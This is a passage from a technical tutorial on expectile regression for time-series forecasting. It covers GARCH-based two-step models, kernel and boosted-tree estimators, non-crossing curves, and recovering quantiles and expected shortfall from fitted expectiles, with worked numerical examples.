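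A short memory also ties the forecasts to the estimation period, because with only two or three days of past returns in the equation, the constant has to account for that period's average volatility. During the estimation period, 10.2% of the S&P 500 returns fell below the fitted expectile, but only 3.2% did in the following 500 days, when the market was much calmer. When Kuan and colleagues estimated on data from 1996 to 2002 and forecast 2003, the shares were closer, at 10.7% and 7.1%. Adding a lagged expectile to the equation helps, and so does refitting on a moving window.

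Another way to handle changing conditions is to let the coefficients switch. Foroni, Merlo and Petrella (2024), in *Expectile hidden Markov regression models for analyzing cryptocurrency returns*, assume that the market is in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own expectile line, and moves between them with fixed probabilities. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the probability of each state on each day and refitting each line by reweighted least squares, with those probabilities as extra weights. In Bitcoin returns from 2014 to 2022, they found clear spells of calm and turbulence.

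Their regression uses the other market variables from the same day as the return, so a forecaster would need lagged values instead. Tomorrow's state is also uncertain, and averaging the expectiles of the states does not give the expectile of tomorrow's return. Suppose returns are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in a calm state and 3 in a turbulent one, and tomorrow is calm with probability 0.9. The 0.05-expectiles of the two states are −1.14 and −3.42, and their weighted average is −1.37. The balance condition for the mixture gives a 0.05-expectile of −1.52 for tomorrow's return.

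Prices within the day give more information about current volatility than a single closing return. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) includes versions of Taylor's models that replace the return with the day's range or with realised volatility, which is calculated by adding up squared returns over short intervals. The version with separate slopes for gains and losses still uses the sign of the return, because losses usually raise volatility more than gains do.

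Sasaki and Omori (2026), in *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models*, use intraday data about the tail itself. They take a low quantile of a day's three-minute returns, 130 of them in a US trading day, and scale it up to a daily figure RQ_t, the realised quantile. Their model has two equations:

e_t = β₀ + β₁ e_{t−1} + β₂ RQ_{t−1}

RQ_t = a + b e_t + noise

Substituting the second equation into the first shows that a shock fades only if β₁ + β₂b lies between −1 and 1, and they impose this condition. They estimate the model by drawing many sets of coefficients from a Bayesian posterior, with the asymmetric normal density as a working likelihood. Each draw gives its own forecast, so the forecasts reflect uncertainty about the coefficients. This likelihood understated the uncertainty of tail curves in smooth regression, so the spread of the draws may be too narrow here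 as well. The method is also slow, because they choose τ by grid search and repeat the sampling for every candidate value.

### Volatility first, then the expectile

A two-step model estimates the volatility equation once and uses it at every level. Fernandes, Henriques and Mendes (2026), in *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles*, study returns of the form y_t = σ_t η_t, where η_t has mean 0, variance 1 and the same distribution every day. A common choice for the volatility is the GARCH(1,1) model:

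σ²_{t+1} = ω + a y_t² + b σ_t²

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate ω, a and b by maximising the likelihood that would hold if η were normal. The estimates are consistent even if it is not.
2. Divide each return by its fitted volatility to get standardised residuals.
3. Compute the τ-expectile ξ of these residuals with the reweighting algorithm.
4. Multiply ξ by the volatility forecast for the next day.

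Only the third step depends on τ, so extra levels need almost no additional computation. The forecasts cannot cross, because they are the expectiles of one set of residuals times the same positive number. But the method assumes that the shape of the distribution never changes. If returns become more skewed in a crisis, the model widens all the expectiles in proportion and misses the change in skewness.

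For a target whose mean also moves, a mean equation comes first. Suppose a town's daily electricity use in megawatt-hours (MWh) follows

m_{t+1} = 100 + 0.8 y_t

σ²_{t+1} = 20 + 0.2 (y_t − m_t)² + 0.6 σ_t²

where m is the mean forecast. Suppose also that the standardised residuals of the past 1,000 days have expectiles −1.1 at level 0.05, 0 at level 0.5 and 1.3 at level 0.95. Today's forecast had mean 510 and standard deviation 10, and the town used 530. The calculation for tomorrow is:

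- Mean: 100 + 0.8 × 530 = 524.
- Variance: 20 + 0.2 × 20² + 0.6 × 10² = 160, so the standard deviation is 12.65.
- 0.05-expectile: 524 − 1.1 × 12.65 = 510.1.
- 0.5-expectile: 524.
- 0.95-expectile: 524 + 1.3 × 12.65 = 540.4.

If today's forecast had been exactly right at 530, tomorrow's mean would be the same, but the standard deviation would be 8.94 and the outer expectiles would be 514.2 and 535.6. Today's forecast error of 20 MWh widens the gap between those expectiles from 21 to 30 MWh.

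### How uncertain the forecast is

A forecast of an expectile has its own error, because the forecaster estimates both the volatility equation and ξ from a finite sample. Fernandes and colleagues derive the large-sample variance of the two-step forecast. In simplified notation, it is V/n with

V = σ²_{n+1} (A + ξ² d′Σd + 2ξ d′C)

A is the variance that the estimate of ξ would have if the true residuals were known. Σ describes the error in the volatility coefficients, and C describes how that error varies with the error in ξ. The vector d measures how much more strongly tomorrow's volatility responds to the coefficients, in percentage terms, than an average day's volatility does.

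Many errors in the coefficients cancel, so only the difference from an average day matters. If wrong coefficients make every fitted volatility 5% too high, the standardised residuals come out about 5% too small, and the product in the fourth step does not change. The remaining error is largest when tomorrow's volatility depends on the coefficients in an unusual way, such as just after a shock.

An approximate 95% interval for the expectile is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 √(V/n). It describes uncertainty about the expectile, so it should not be expected to contain 95% of outcomes. In the electricity example, if the residuals are close to normal, the error in ξ alone gives the 0.05-expectile a standard error of about 0.6 MWh.

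Fernandes and colleagues tested the intervals at τ = 0.05 on simulated returns with an annual volatility of 20%, or about 1.26% a day. They used normal and Student t errors, two degrees of persistence in volatility, and 10,000 samples per setting. The table shows an easy and a hard case for the GARCH model. The errors are in percentage points, and the expectile averages roughly −1.4% in the normal case.

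| Days of data | Normal errors, low persistence: typical error | Coverage | Student t (4 df), high persistence: typical error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.116 | 93.8% | 0.645 | 92.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.075 | 94.2% | 0.176 | 93.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.048 | 95.1% | 0.120 | 94.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.033 | 95.2% | 0.105 | 94.6% |

Coverage stayed between 92.7% and 95.2% across all the settings, which is good given that a Student t with 4 degrees of freedom violates the theory's moment conditions. But a forecast with good coverage can still be too imprecise to be useful. In the hard case with 500 days, the typical error is almost half the size of the expectile, and the intervals cover the expectile only because they are often very wide. About 1,000 days is a sensible minimum for heavy-tailed data.

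These simulations always fitted the correct volatility equation. With real data the equation is only an approximation, and the intervals do not account for this.

More extreme levels are much harder to estimate. Fernandes and colleagues forecast the daily changes of three cryptocurrencies and the euro against the dollar, refitting on windows of 1,000 days. For Bitcoin, the expectile level that matched the 1% quantile averaged 0.0034. The forecast loss at that level averaged a little over 10%, and its 95% interval averaged 7.6 percentage points wide. The normal approximation is also doubtful, because only about ten days in each window lie beyond the 1% quantile. At matched levels, the expectile intervals were wider than those for value at risk for three of the four currencies. Fernandes and colleagues stress that expectile intervals are narrower, but their comparison sets τ equal to α.

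### Kernel curves for long series

The volatility equations above fix in advance how yesterday affects tomorrow. A kernel method learns the relationship from similar days in the past. To forecast when today's predictor has the value x, the local linear version fits a line to the days on which the predictor was close to x:

minimise Σ w_t K((x_t − x)/h) (y_t − β₀ − β₁(x_t − x))²

The kernel K gives the most weight to days whose predictor values are closest to x and none to days beyond a distance h, the bandwidth. The fitted β₀ is the estimated expectile at x. In large samples, the usual formulas for independent data still hold for series in which the dependence between days fades as the time between them grows, because days with similar predictor values are mostly far apart in time.

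The usual way to solve this is to run the reweighting algorithm at every x, level and candidate bandwidth. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference of Conditional Expectile Functions in Large-Scale Time Series Data*, replace it with a direct calculation. They rewrite the balance condition as a ratio:

E((y − Y)₊ | x) / E((Y − y)₊ | x) = τ/(1−τ)

The ratio of average shortfall to average excess rises with y. The method computes the smoothing weights for x once, estimates both averages at each candidate y by going through the sorted outcomes, and takes the y at which the ratio reaches τ/(1−τ). It needs no iteration and can use the same averages for every level τ.

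On 10,825 days of S&P 500 data from 1980 to 2022, with the previous day's return as the only predictor, the direct method took about 4,500 seconds at each level τ, while the reweighting method took about 80,000 seconds at τ = 0.1. The direct method also had a lower loss over the last 500 days, at 0.291 against 0.295 for τ = 0.05 and 0.279 against 0.351 for τ = 0.95.

Zhang and Zhong also simulated series of 200 and 400 observations. The direct method's mean squared error was no higher than reweighting's in 118 of 120 settings. In the other two, both at τ = 0.9 with heavy-tailed errors and 200 observations, it was much higher (0.527 against 0.081 in one of them).

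They explain the gain in accuracy with a theorem that the direct estimator always has the lower variance in large samples. This cannot be right, because at τ = 0.5 both methods reduce to the same weighted average of the outcomes, so with the same bandwidth they give identical forecasts. The variance formula wrongly leaves out the covariance between the estimated shortfall and the estimated excess, which is negative because each day adds to only one of them. Including it makes the two variances equal.

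In the simulations, the direct estimates still have more bias and less spread at τ = 0.5. Wider bandwidths would produce this pattern, and they probably explain much of the reported gain at the other levels too. The intervals are unaffected, because the variance estimate that Zhang and Zhong use in practice follows the correct formula. In their simulations, the direct method's 95% intervals covered the true value 88% to 96% of the time.

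The speed gain does not depend on the theorem, but its size depends on how efficient the programs are. At τ = 0.5, the reweighting program took 29,000 seconds, even though a single weighted regression gives the answer. With efficient code, a forecaster with ten thousand days of data and one predictor can use either method.

The bandwidth matters more than the algorithm. Zhang and Zhong choose the bandwidth by validating on later data, using four consecutive blocks at the end of the series, each a tenth of the series' length.

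Kernel curves are unreliable where similar days are scarce. A one-day fall of 5% is rare even in four decades of stock returns, so the forecast for the following day is based on only a few cases. Adding predictors makes similar days scarcer. If a window covers 20% of the range of each predictor and the predictors are independent and evenly spread, it contains 2,000 of 10,000 days with one predictor but only 80 with three, which is far too few for a stable estimate of a 0.05-expectile.

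*Flexible Expectile Regression in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Yang, Zhang and Zou, 2015) presents an estimator that can handle several interacting predictors. It fits a single function for all values of the predictors, built from a similarity measure between x and every past observation, with a penalty on the function's complexity. The standard calculation stores the similarity of every pair of observations, which is 100 million numbers for 10,000 days.

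Series that never stop growing, such as sensor readings, need a method that does not revisit old data. *Scalable Estimation and Inference for Varying Coefficient Expectile Regression with Streaming Data* (2026) develops one for coefficients that vary smoothly with another variable. The idea is easiest to see in a linear model, where each new observation moves the coefficients a small step:

β ← β + s w_t (y_t − x_t′β) x_t

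Here s is the step size. Averaging the coefficients over all the steps removes most of the noise that single observations introduce. But the average responds slowly if the relationship changes, so a drifting series needs a constant step size and an average over recent steps only.

### Boosted trees and neural networks

Machine-learning methods can find interactions that nobody specified among dozens of predictors, such as lags, calendar variables and weather forecasts. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric location-scale models* (2023) traces boosted expectile trees to Yang and Zou in 2015 and a neural network version to 2017.

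Boosting builds a forecast as a sum of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. The popular program XGBoost approximates the loss around the current forecast with a quadratic. März (2019), in *XGBoostLSS*, gives the objective for each new tree f as

Σ (g_i f(x_i) + ½ h_i f(x_i)²) + penalty

where g_i and h_i are the first and second derivatives of the loss for observation i. Minimising it gives each leaf, or final group of observations, the value −Σg / (Σh + λ), where λ is a penalty on large leaf values.

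If r_i is the current residual, the asymmetric squared loss has gradient g_i = −2w_i r_i and second derivative h_i = 2w_i. Without L2 regularization (λ = 0), the leaf value is Σ w_i r_i / Σ w_i, which is one round of the reweighting algorithm inside the leaf. For example, if a leaf has residuals −3, −1, 2 and 6 at τ = 0.8, the weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and the leaf value is 5.6 / 2 = 2.8. The exact 0.8-expectile is 3.14, so only a small correction is left for later trees.

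The pinball loss has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at its kink, so the h values in a leaf sum to zero. Only the penalty λ then keeps the leaf value finite, and the size of the step doesn't depend on the scale of the data. Quantile boosting programs therefore replace h with a constant and then reset each leaf to a quantile of its residuals. *CatBoostLSS* (2020), which extends the boosting program CatBoost, instead uses expectile regression because it needs both the first and second derivatives to be non-zero.

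As with spline penalties, using the same λ at every level smooths tail curves more than the mean curve. In a leaf of 100 observations with normal errors, λ = 1 shrinks the leaf value by 1% at τ = 0.5 and by about 9% at τ = 0.99. XGBoost also requires a minimum sum of h in each leaf, which rules out many more splits in the tails. The forecaster should therefore tune both settings at each level.

Neural networks need only the first derivative of the loss, and they train more steadily with the asymmetric squared loss because its gradient shrinks as the forecast approaches the outcome. The gradient of the pinball loss has a fixed size on each side of the forecast, however small the error. *Reframing Video Inverse Tone Mapping as Blind Posterior Inference* (2026), a paper on video processing, gives this as a reason to prefer expectiles. Its network already used a squared loss, so the switch changed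 only the weights on the errors and took two lines of code.

The drawback of expectile regression is its sensitivity to extreme days. Clipping each observation's gradient, a common remedy, changes what the network estimates, because the clipped loss grows linearly for large errors, like the pinball loss. Taking the logarithm of the target or dividing it by recent volatility is usually better.

A tree's forecast is constant within each leaf, so a tree model cannot follow a trend, such as yearly growth in electricity demand, beyond the levels in its training data. Forecasting the change from last week, or the ratio to a recent average, mostly solves this. The curves for different expectile levels can also cross, because each comes from a separate model. *CatBoostLSS* reports crossing in its example on Munich rents and warns that it is most likely in small data sets. A neural network can prevent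 crossing by predicting one expectile and the positive gaps between neighbouring levels.

Both methods are flexible enough to memorise unusual days, so the forecaster should choose the number of trees, or when to stop training, by testing on a later block of time. Neither method has a simple standard error like the one for two-step models. A rough substitute is to refit on resampled blocks of consecutive days and look at the spread of the forecasts.

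### Choosing among the four

| Construction | Data | Predictors | Dependence it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step volatility model | About 1,000 observations or more | The target's own past, plus a few in the mean equation | Spread that changes over time while the shape stays the same |
| Autoregressive expectile model | Several thousand, or fewer with intraday data | Past returns, range or realised volatility | Tails that react differently from each other or from the centre |
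| Kernel curve | Several thousand or more | One or two | A curved effect of a recent value |
| Boosted trees or neural network | Tens of thousands, or many related series | Dozens or more | Interactions among many lags and outside variables |

The sample sizes are rules of thumb for levels between about 0.05 and 0.95, and more extreme levels need more data. With fewer than about 500 observations, a linear expectile regression on one or two lagged variables is safer than any of the four.

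For most single series, the two-step model is the best starting point. It uses all the data at every level, its forecasts for different levels do not cross, and a formula gives its uncertainty. To check its main assumption, the forecaster can split the standardised residuals into calm and turbulent periods and compare their expectiles. If the expectiles differ by more than their standard errors, the natural next step is an autoregressive model fitted separately at each level.

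Dependence between observations also affects how much data a forecaster effectively has. Ten thousand hourly readings cover only about 14 months, which include just one or two winters, too few for a boosted model to learn how cold spells affect demand. The number of separate relevant episodes, such as cold spells, is a better guide to sample size than the number of rows.

A volatility forecast from a two-step model can also serve as a predictor in a linear expectile regression or a boosted model, which then has to learn only how the other variables change the forecast. If the extra variables do not lower the loss on later data, the two-step forecast is enough.

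## Turning fitted expectiles into quantiles, probabilities and expected shortfall

As Atanane and colleagues note, expectiles do not provide percentile thresholds directly, so a forecaster who needs a probability or an interval has to convert them. For each setting of the predictors, the forecaster takes the value of every fitted curve, finds the distribution with those expectiles, and calculates the probability or interval from that distribution.

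### Checking that the curves are in order

Fitted expectile curves can cross because each has its own sampling error, and crossed expectiles can't come from any distribution. Before converting the curves, the forecaster should check for crossings at every predictor setting that the forecasts will use, because curves that are in order throughout the training data can cross just beyond it.

Schulze Waltrup and colleagues measured how often fitted lines cross. They simulated data from y = 4 + 3x + ε, with x uniform between −1 and 1 and with normal, chi-squared (2 degrees of freedom) or Student t (3 degrees of freedom) errors, generating 1,000 data sets for each error distribution and sample size (49, 199 or 499). They fitted quantile lines at eleven levels from 0.01 to 0.99 and expectile lines at the matching levels h(α), then counted crossings between neighbouring lines within the observed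 range of x. The true lines are parallel, so every crossing comes from sampling error.

The table gives some of the counts per 1,000 data sets, with expectiles before the slash and quantiles after it.

| Neighbouring quantile levels | Normal, n = 199 | Normal, n = 499 | Student t, n = 499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 21 / 564 | 5 / 210 | 48 / 296 |
| 0.02 and 0.05 | 2 / 123 | 0 / 10 | 24 / 27 |
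| 0.05 and 0.10 | 0 / 46 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
| 0.10 and 0.20 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

With normal errors and 499 observations, the two lowest expectile lines crossed in 5 data sets and the two lowest quantile lines in 210. In very small samples, quantile lines also cross nearer the centre. With 49 observations and normal errors, the 0.1 and 0.2 quantile lines crossed in 144 data sets, and the corresponding expectile lines crossed in one. With Student t errors, the difference in crossings is smaller for the outermost pair and almost disappears for the next pair, while between 0.1 and 0.2 expectile lines crossed slightly more often than quantile lines.

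The likely reason is that neighbouring expectile lines use all the observations with nearly the same weights, so their errors mostly move together. Quantile lines depend on fewer observations in the tails. In a sample of 499, only about five observations lie between the 0.01 and 0.02 quantile lines, and each line passes through two observations, so the two lines can tilt in different directions. Heavy tails weaken the advantage of expectiles, because an outlier tilts the outer expectile line more than the inner one.

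These counts cover only ten pairs of lines. A forecast of the whole distribution on a grid of 103 levels has 102 neighbouring pairs, so some crossings are likely even in well-behaved data. *A Continuous Threshold Expectile Model* (2016), which lets expectile lines bend at an unknown point, also treats crossing as rarer for expectiles than for quantiles but still possible.

### What it costs to remove crossings

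An expectile sheet fits all the levels at once, as a surface over the predictor and the level. In Schulze Waltrup and colleagues' version, the surface is linear between neighbouring levels, and its heights at the chosen levels are the expectile curves. The fit minimises the sum of the asymmetric squared losses over all levels, while keeping each curve at or above the one for the next lower level at every observed x. For straight lines, imposing this order at the two ends of the range is enough. Each round of reweighting becomes a quadratic program, a least-squares problem with inequality constraints. If separate fits with the same smoothing are already in order, the constraint leaves them unchanged.

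Where the constraint binds, two curves touch, and at least one of them no longer satisfies its balance condition. *Non-crossing convex quantile regression* (2022) describes the same side effect for quantiles: the share of observations below a constrained curve may no longer be α. Touching curves also cause trouble in the conversion, because a distribution with any spread has different expectiles at different levels. The forecaster should drop one of the two levels where the curves touch. Using a single λ for every level also makes the tail curves somewhat too smooth. In the package expectreg, the constrained version allows one curved or spatial predictor plus linear terms. The package also fits a sheet without constraints, where Schulze Waltrup and colleagues consider crossings unlikely but do not rule them out.

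A bundle prevents crossings through its form. Schnabel and Eilers (2013), in *A location-scale model for non-crossing expectile curves*, write every curve as

e_τ(x) = t(x) + c(τ) s(x)

where t is a common trend, s is the local width and c(τ) is one number per level. As Sobotka, Kneib and colleagues (2024), in *What to expect*, explain, the method first estimates t with a P-spline and subtracts it, then alternates between estimating s and c. The curves cannot cross while s is positive and c rises with τ. A faster variant, modelled on a 1997 proposal by He for quantiles, uses the mean curve as t, estimates s from its residuals, and then needs only one number for each further level.

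A bundle assumes that the distribution has the same shape at every x. Suppose a target is normal at one end of the range of x and exponential at the other. Its standardised expectiles at levels 0.1 and 0.9 are −0.86 and 0.86 at the normal end, and −0.59 and 1.04 at the exponential end. A bundle has to use the same pair at both ends. If the assumption holds, the forecaster recovers one distribution, then shifts and stretches it for each x.

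Sorting is the way to fix crossing that takes the least computation. At each x, the forecaster sorts the fitted values and assigns them to the levels in increasing order. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007) develops this for quantiles by drawing random levels, evaluating the crossed curves at those levels, and taking the quantiles of the results. Sorting never increases the total squared error across levels, for expectiles as well as quantiles. If the true values at two levels are a < b and the fitted values are u > v, swapping the fitted values lowers the sum of squared errors by 2(u−v)(b−a). With true values of 50 and 52 and fitted values of 53 and 51, the sum falls from 10 to 2.

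Sorted curves have kinks where the original curves crossed, and the coefficients of a linear model no longer describe the sorted curves. Sorting also doesn't fix whatever caused the crossings. A few crossings among the most extreme levels do little harm and can be sorted. Crossings nearer the centre usually mean that the curves are too rough or the model has too many predictors, so refitting is better.

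### From expectiles to probabilities by hand

Recovering the distribution from its expectiles uses two results from the uniqueness proof. Each expectile gives the mean exceedance π at one point, and the slope of π is F − 1. This works for any set of expectiles, however they were estimated, as *Expectile smoothing* also points out.

For a target uniform between 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, the 0.8-expectile is 0.667 and the 0.9-expectile is 0.75. The formula π(e_τ) = (1−τ)(e_τ − μ)/(2τ−1) gives

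- π(0.667) = 0.2 × 0.167 / 0.6 = 0.0556
- π(0.75) = 0.1 × 0.25 / 0.8 = 0.0313

So π falls by 0.0243 over a distance of 0.0833, a slope of −0.292, and F averages 0.708 between the two expectiles. This average exactly matches the true value of F at their midpoint, x = 0.708, because F is a straight line here. For other distributions, F reaches its average somewhere between the two expectiles, usually close to the midpoint.

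The same arithmetic gives the chance that an exponential delay with a mean of 10 minutes exceeds 30 minutes. The expectiles at levels 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99 are 24.9, 31.2 and 36.2 minutes, where π is 0.828, 0.442 and 0.267. The chance of exceeding a value therefore averages 6.1% between 24.9 and 31.2 minutes, and 3.5% between 31.2 and 36.2 minutes. Placing these averages at the midpoints of their intervals and interpolating gives 5.2% at 30 minutes, compared with a true value of 5.0%.

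Differences between neighbouring values of π are small, so errors in the curves matter a great deal. The uniform target has 0.8-, 0.9- and 0.95-expectiles of 0.667, 0.75 and 0.813. If the fitted 0.9-expectile is 0.76 instead of 0.75, the three values are still in order, but F averages 0.75 between the first two and 0.72 between the last two, which is impossible because a distribution function cannot fall. An increasing set of expectiles, unlike an increasing set of quantiles, need not describe any distribution, so removing the crossings is necessary but not sufficient.

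In a single sample without predictors, the recovered F cannot decrease, because the sample expectiles are the expectiles of the sample's own distribution. Separately fitted regression curves may not be the expectiles of any distribution, so the recovered F can decrease. Schulze Waltrup and colleagues attribute such decreases to numerical inaccuracy, but estimation error in the curves can also cause them.

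A finer grid makes the recovered F more sensitive to errors in the fitted expectiles. If the neighbouring levels are 0.89 and 0.90, an error of 0.001 in the upper expectile changes F by 0.034. In practice the errors of neighbouring curves largely cancel, but a forecaster who uses a hundred levels still needs a method that smooths the result.

### Counting the observations below each curve

Efron avoided the arithmetic by fitting many expectile curves and calculating the share of observations below each one. The curve with 5% of the observations below it is the estimate of the 0.05-quantile. Taylor used the same method in 2008 for his autoregressive models.

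Counting is simple, and the resulting quantile curve is as smooth as the expectile curve. But the count uses only whether each observation falls above or below the curve. In a sample of 500, a share of 5% has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so the true share below the chosen curve could easily be 3% or 7%. For the 1% quantile in a sample of 200, the choice of curve depends on two observations. Schulze Waltrup and colleagues judge the method inefficient for this reason, especially at extreme levels.

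The count also pools observations from all the predictor settings, so it is reliable only if h(α) does not change with the predictors. If h(α) does change, 5% of all observations may lie below the curve while the share is 2% at one end of the predictors' range and 8% at the other.

### Recovery by penalised least squares

The 2015 method of Schulze Waltrup and colleagues recovers a separate distribution at each setting. For a grid of L levels that includes 0.5, it takes the following steps:

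1. Take the fitted expectiles m₁ < … < m_L at the chosen setting. The one at level 0.5 is the mean μ.
2. Add an artificial lower endpoint m₀ = m₁ − (m₂ − m₁) and an upper endpoint m_{L+1} = m_L + (m_L − m_{L−1}).
3. Let δ_j be the unknown probability between m_{j−1} and m_j, spread evenly over that interval. Then F(m_l) = δ₁ + … + δ_l.
4. Compute the part of the mean that comes from outcomes up to m_l as G(m_l) = c₁δ₁ + … + c_lδ_l, where c_j is the midpoint of interval j.
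5. Choose the probabilities δ_j so that every m_l comes as close as possible to the expectile that they imply.
6. Join the values of F with straight lines, and invert the result to get quantiles.

The expectile implied in step 5 is

((1−τ_l) G(m_l) + τ_l (μ − G(m_l))) / ((1−τ_l) F(m_l) + τ_l (1 − F(m_l)))

which is the weighted average of all outcomes, with weight 1−τ_l below m_l and τ_l above it. The method minimises the sum of the squared differences between m_l and this value. At level 0.5 the two sides agree whatever the probabilities are, so that equation contains no information. In its place, the method requires the recovered distribution to have mean μ. It also requires every δ_j to be at least zero and all of them to add up to 1, which rules out the falling F of the hand example.

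The paper's main text gives c_j as half the difference of m_j and m_{j−1}, but the equation for the mean in its appendix holds only if c_j is half their sum, the midpoint.

A penalty keeps the recovered density from jumping between neighbouring intervals. The density in interval j is δ_j divided by the interval's width, and the penalty is λ times the sum of squared differences between neighbouring densities. Schulze Waltrup and colleagues suggest setting λ to the squared variance of the data, but used five times that value in their simulations. Scaling λ this way makes the result independent of the data's units, because squared errors in the expectiles have units of y² and squared densities have units of 1/y². The penalty is off by default in expectreg.

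The program in Eilers and Marx's *Estimate expectile curves and density at age 15 (Dutch boys data)* (2019) fits 14 expectile curves of weight against age, at levels from 0.001 to 0.999, to a sample of 1,000 boys, and evaluates them at age 15. It then estimates a probability for each whole kilogram from 20 to 100. The 14 balance conditions and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 give 15 equations for 81 unknowns. Many distributions satisfy them, so a penalty on the second differences of the log probabilities selects a smooth one. Working with logarithms keeps every probability positive without constraints. The method does not need endpoints calculated from the outermost expectiles, but the user has to choose the range.

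The program ends with a check that works with any recovery method. It computes the expectiles of the recovered distribution and plots them against the fitted expectiles. If the two sets differ by more than the standard errors of the fitted curves, the penalty is too strong, the endpoints are wrong, or no distribution has the fitted expectiles.

Both methods handle one setting at a time, so at the seven seconds that Schulze Waltrup and colleagues needed for 459 levels, 10,000 forecasts would take about 19 hours. Grids of about a hundred levels take much less time, and a bundle needs only one recovery.

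### What the 2015 simulation shows about accuracy

Schulze Waltrup and colleagues compared quantiles recovered in this way with ordinary and smoothed sample quantiles. They drew 1,000 samples of 199 observations and 1,000 of 499 from each of three distributions: a standard normal, a chi-squared with 2 degrees of freedom and a Student t with 3 degrees of freedom. The recovery ran without failure in all 6,000 samples.

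For the two symmetric distributions, the recovered inner quantiles had a root mean squared error 5–10% lower than the smoothed sample quantiles, a reduction that would otherwise take about 11–23% more data. At most levels the recovered quantiles were also more accurate than the unsmoothed sample quantiles, especially in the tails, where smoothing helps most.

The simulation used no predictors, so it gives limited evidence about regression. In a single sample, the expectiles at all levels determine the sample's distribution, so recovering that distribution exactly would give the ordinary sample quantiles. The gain must therefore come from the smoothing, which results from using fewer levels than observations, spreading probability evenly within intervals, and penalising jumps. The smoothing also explains why the method did well under the Student t, for which expectiles are less precise than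 quantiles.

In regression, the precision of the fitted curves also matters. The recovered distribution should keep much of the precision that expectile curves gain under normal errors, but smoothing it cannot correct a curve that an outlier has tilted across the whole range of x.

### Reading off intervals, densities and expected excesses

A central 90% interval runs from the recovered 0.05-quantile to the recovered 0.95-quantile. The recovered quantiles cannot cross, because they come from a single increasing function at each setting.

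Schulze Waltrup and colleagues illustrate this with the rents of 3,080 Munich apartments. For the 421 apartments between 45 and 55 square metres, modelled without predictors, the recovered quantiles of rent per square metre almost coincided with the sample quantiles, except for small differences in the tails. They then fitted an expectile sheet over floor space and recovered 11 quantiles at 5-square-metre intervals from 25 to 155 square metres. Rent per square metre fell with size up to about 100 square metres and then stayed roughly constant. Non-crossing quantile splines gave similar but more angular curves. The comparison was visual, so it does not show which method would forecast better.

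Errors in the fitted expectiles affect the mean exceedance π least, F more and the density most, because π is computed directly from the expectiles, F is the slope of π plus one, and the density is the slope of F. In the uniform example, the error of 0.01 in one expectile raises π at 0.76 from 0.029 to 0.033. It raises F between the first two expectiles by 0.04, and without constraints it changes the density from 1 to about −0.5. A forecaster should therefore give little weight to small bumps in a recovered density.

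Decisions often depend on π itself. If a ward has 55 beds, π(55) is the expected number of patients who will not find one. If a penalty clause charges for each minute of delay beyond 31.2 minutes, and the delay is exponential with a mean of 10 minutes, the expected charge is 0.44 times the rate per minute. Interpolating π between neighbouring expectiles gives these figures without recovering F.

### Expected shortfall

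Expected shortfall is the mean outcome given that the outcome lies beyond a chosen quantile. For the lower tail of a return it is E(Y | Y < q_α). The obvious estimate averages the observations below the estimated quantile, but there are few of them. In 2008 Taylor proposed a formula that uses an expectile instead.

To derive it, let e be the τ-expectile that equals the α-quantile, and write S for the average shortfall E(e−Y)₊. The average excess E(Y−e)₊ is S + μ − e, so the balance condition becomes

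τ (S + μ − e) = (1−τ) S

and therefore S = τ(μ−e)/(1−2τ). The shortfall S is also the probability α of an outcome below e times the average distance of such outcomes from e, which means S = α(e − ES). Combining the two gives

ES = e − τ(μ−e) / ((1−2τ) α)

For a return with a normal distribution, mean 0 and standard deviation 1%, the 2.5% quantile is −1.96%, which equals the expectile at level 0.00477. The correction is 0.00477 × 1.96 / (0.99046 × 0.025) = 0.38 percentage points, so the expected shortfall is −2.34%, the exact value for the normal distribution. For the upper tail, the formula is e + π(e)/P(Y > e).

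The formula needs α, the probability of an outcome below the expectile, and a wrong value can make the expected shortfall seriously wrong. Under the Student t with 4 degrees of freedom scaled to the same variance, the 0.00477-expectile is −2.50%, and only about 1.2% of outcomes lie below it. A forecaster who assumes normality and uses α = 0.025 gets an expected shortfall of −2.98%. The correct value is −3.50% beyond this expectile and −2.82% beyond the true 2.5% quantile.

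Taylor found α by counting observations, while Schulze Waltrup and colleagues calculated it from the recovered distribution. They compared the two methods on 1,860 daily returns of the French CAC 40 index from 1991 to 1998, using an expectile sheet that was smooth in time, with time as the only predictor. The counting method gave expected shortfall curves at 5% and 95% that followed the data too closely, most visibly in a calm period around day 1,300. This judgement too is based on a plot, not on a score for later data. The sheet's forecasts for the days after the sample extended the last fitted values in a straight line. For real forecasts, Schulze Waltrup and colleagues recommend recovering the distribution from autoregressive expectile models.

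### The outermost levels

The artificial endpoint fixes the probability beyond the last expectile, because that probability, spread evenly up to the endpoint, has to reproduce π(m_L):

P(Y > m_L) = 2π(m_L) / (m_{L+1} − m_L)

For the exponential delays, if the last two grid levels are 0.98 and 0.99, the endpoint is 5 minutes beyond the last expectile of 36.2 minutes. The formula then gives a probability of 10.7% beyond 36.2 minutes, while the true probability is 2.7%. With 10.7% there, the balance condition at 0.98 holds only if the interval just below 36.2 minutes has a negative probability. The constraints forbid this, so the least-squares fit misses several conditions. If the last two levels are 0.999 and 0.9999, the formula gives 0.066% beyond the last expectile, close to the true value of 0.064%.

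Expectile levels a factor of ten apart also work well for a normal target. But for a tail that falls off like the power −3, the rule puts almost twice the correct probability just beyond the last expectile and none further out. In expectreg, the forecaster can set the endpoints directly, for example to the smallest and largest observations or to physical limits such as zero rainfall. Recovering the distribution twice, with different endpoints, shows which quantiles depend on that choice and so need further work before they go into a forecast.

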